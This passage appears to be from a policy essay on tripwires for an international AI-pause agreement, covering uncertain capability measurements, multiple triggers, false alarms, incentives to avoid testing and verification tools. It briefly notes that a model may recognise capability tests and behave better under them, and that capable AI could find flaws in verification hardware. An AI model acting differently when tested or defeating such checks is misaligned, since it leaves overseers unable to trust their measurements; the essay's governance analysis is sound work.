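A tripwire's central weakness is that it turns an uncertain measurement into a yes-or-no decision. In October, for example, METR assessed that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times the earlier rate. If an agreement between two governments had required a pause at double that rate, they could have cited the same assessment as proof of opposite conclusions about whether the condition was met.

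#### Wide margins

The simplest response is to set the line lower. One plausible error in METR's method shifts time horizons by a factor of 2.3. To allow for true horizons that much longer than the measured ones, the parties would have to lower the line from 126 hours to about 55. Models would cross that in less than four months. If the measurements were right, the restraint would begin four months earlier than necessary.

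Four months of unnecessary restraint is a small sacrifice if the danger is serious. But allowing for each further uncertainty lowers the threshold again, and two or three would put it below what models can already do. The tripwire would then take effect immediately, and the governments that accepted it because it required nothing of them at first would probably object.

#### Several triggers

Using several measurements makes it less likely that one bad test will hide the danger. Suppose an agreement has three triggers. Each has a 70 percent chance of going off in time if the danger is real, and a 10 percent chance of going off in a year when it isn't. If the three are independent, the result depends on how many the parties require:

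| Triggers required | Chance of catching a real danger | Chance of a false alarm in a safe year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97% | 27% |
| Any two | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

The parties don't have to choose a single rule. One trigger could lead to an immediate inspection and two to a pause.

The figures would be much worse if the triggers failed together. Three capability tests are not independent if a model can recognise all three. A better combination would include different kinds of evidence, such as a capability test, records of how much research AI is doing, and employee reports. Wagman's and Kaplan's lists both include some of this variety, but a company that hides one kind of evidence may hide the others too.

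#### Restraint when evidence is missing

The parties could also agree to treat missing evidence as a crossed line. For example, a developer could begin a large training run only if an inspector had tested its latest model within the past 60 days and found it below the line. This rule deals with unreliable tests better than a wide margin does, because a developer that wants to continue has to produce a convincing result.

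But Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If he is right, the rule amounts to a ban with no clear end. A state that is behind could also prolong the restraint by rejecting every test its rival passes. The agreement would need a standard for acceptable evidence, a deadline for objections and a judge that neither side controls.

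### False alarms

A false alarm stops useful work and makes people less willing to obey the next alarm. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance in a given year that a dangerous capability is approaching. If any one of the three triggers in the example can start a pause, about 70 percent of alarms will be false, compared with about 25 percent if two are required.

A state could deliberately raise a false alarm to stop a rival's training run, by exaggerating an incident or leaking a misleading test result. Requiring both governments to confirm every alarm would prevent this, but it would also let either one block a real alarm. A possible compromise is to let each side call a short pause on its own a few times a year and require both to agree on a longer one. The inspection quotas in the nuclear test ban talks were similarly meant to limit how often one side could disrupt the other on a suspicion.

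The response could also depend on the strength of the evidence. A strange result could be enough to stop one training run for two weeks while inspectors look at it, since that causes little disruption, but shutting down every large cluster in two countries should require much stronger evidence.

### Reasons not to measure

A company that will have to stop if it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for it. It can put off the test, give the model poor tools or define the ability so narrowly that no model qualifies. If accidents are the trigger, it has a similar reason to keep them quiet. A company can also work up to a limit and report that it hasn't crossed it, and round numbers make this easier. Such a report can reveal very little, as with Anthropic's public statement that its research speed-up was below a factor of two.

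If restraint is the default, a developer doesn't benefit from putting off a test, because it can't continue without a result. Inspectors could reduce the other problems by choosing the tests and their dates. The agreement could also punish hidden incidents more severely than reported ones, so that a laboratory that quickly discloses an accident faces a shorter pause than one that waits for a whistleblower to reveal it.

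None of this covers a project that inspectors don't know about. A tripwire might make such a project more attractive, because a state that expected the tripwire to stop its declared work could move some of that work to hidden chips beforehand. The chip counts and searches would therefore need to begin when the agreement is signed, well before anyone crosses the tripwire.

### Starting with the restraint in place

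Tying restraint to the readiness of a verification tool avoids several of these problems. Inspectors would test a network tap or a chip sensor instead of a model, which might recognise the test and behave better. Engineers from both countries could test the same device by attacking it. The delay calculation would also matter less, because the restraint would already be in force.

The restraint would still have to be one that inspectors can check with today's tools. They could check a ban on building large new data centres, but not a ban on larger training runs in existing ones, because they lack a tool that shows what those data centres are computing.

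A verification tool that passes red-team testing may fail later, since more capable AI could find flaws that the red teams missed. The agreement could require regular retesting and reinstate the restraint whenever someone defeats the tool.

Lifting the restraint also carries a danger. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a perplexity limit would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended. The same would happen under a ban on new data centres. If algorithms improved threefold a year during a two-year wait for a verification tool, the same chips could do nine times as much when the ban ended, even before anyone built more. The parties could raise the limit in steps and test models again before each one.
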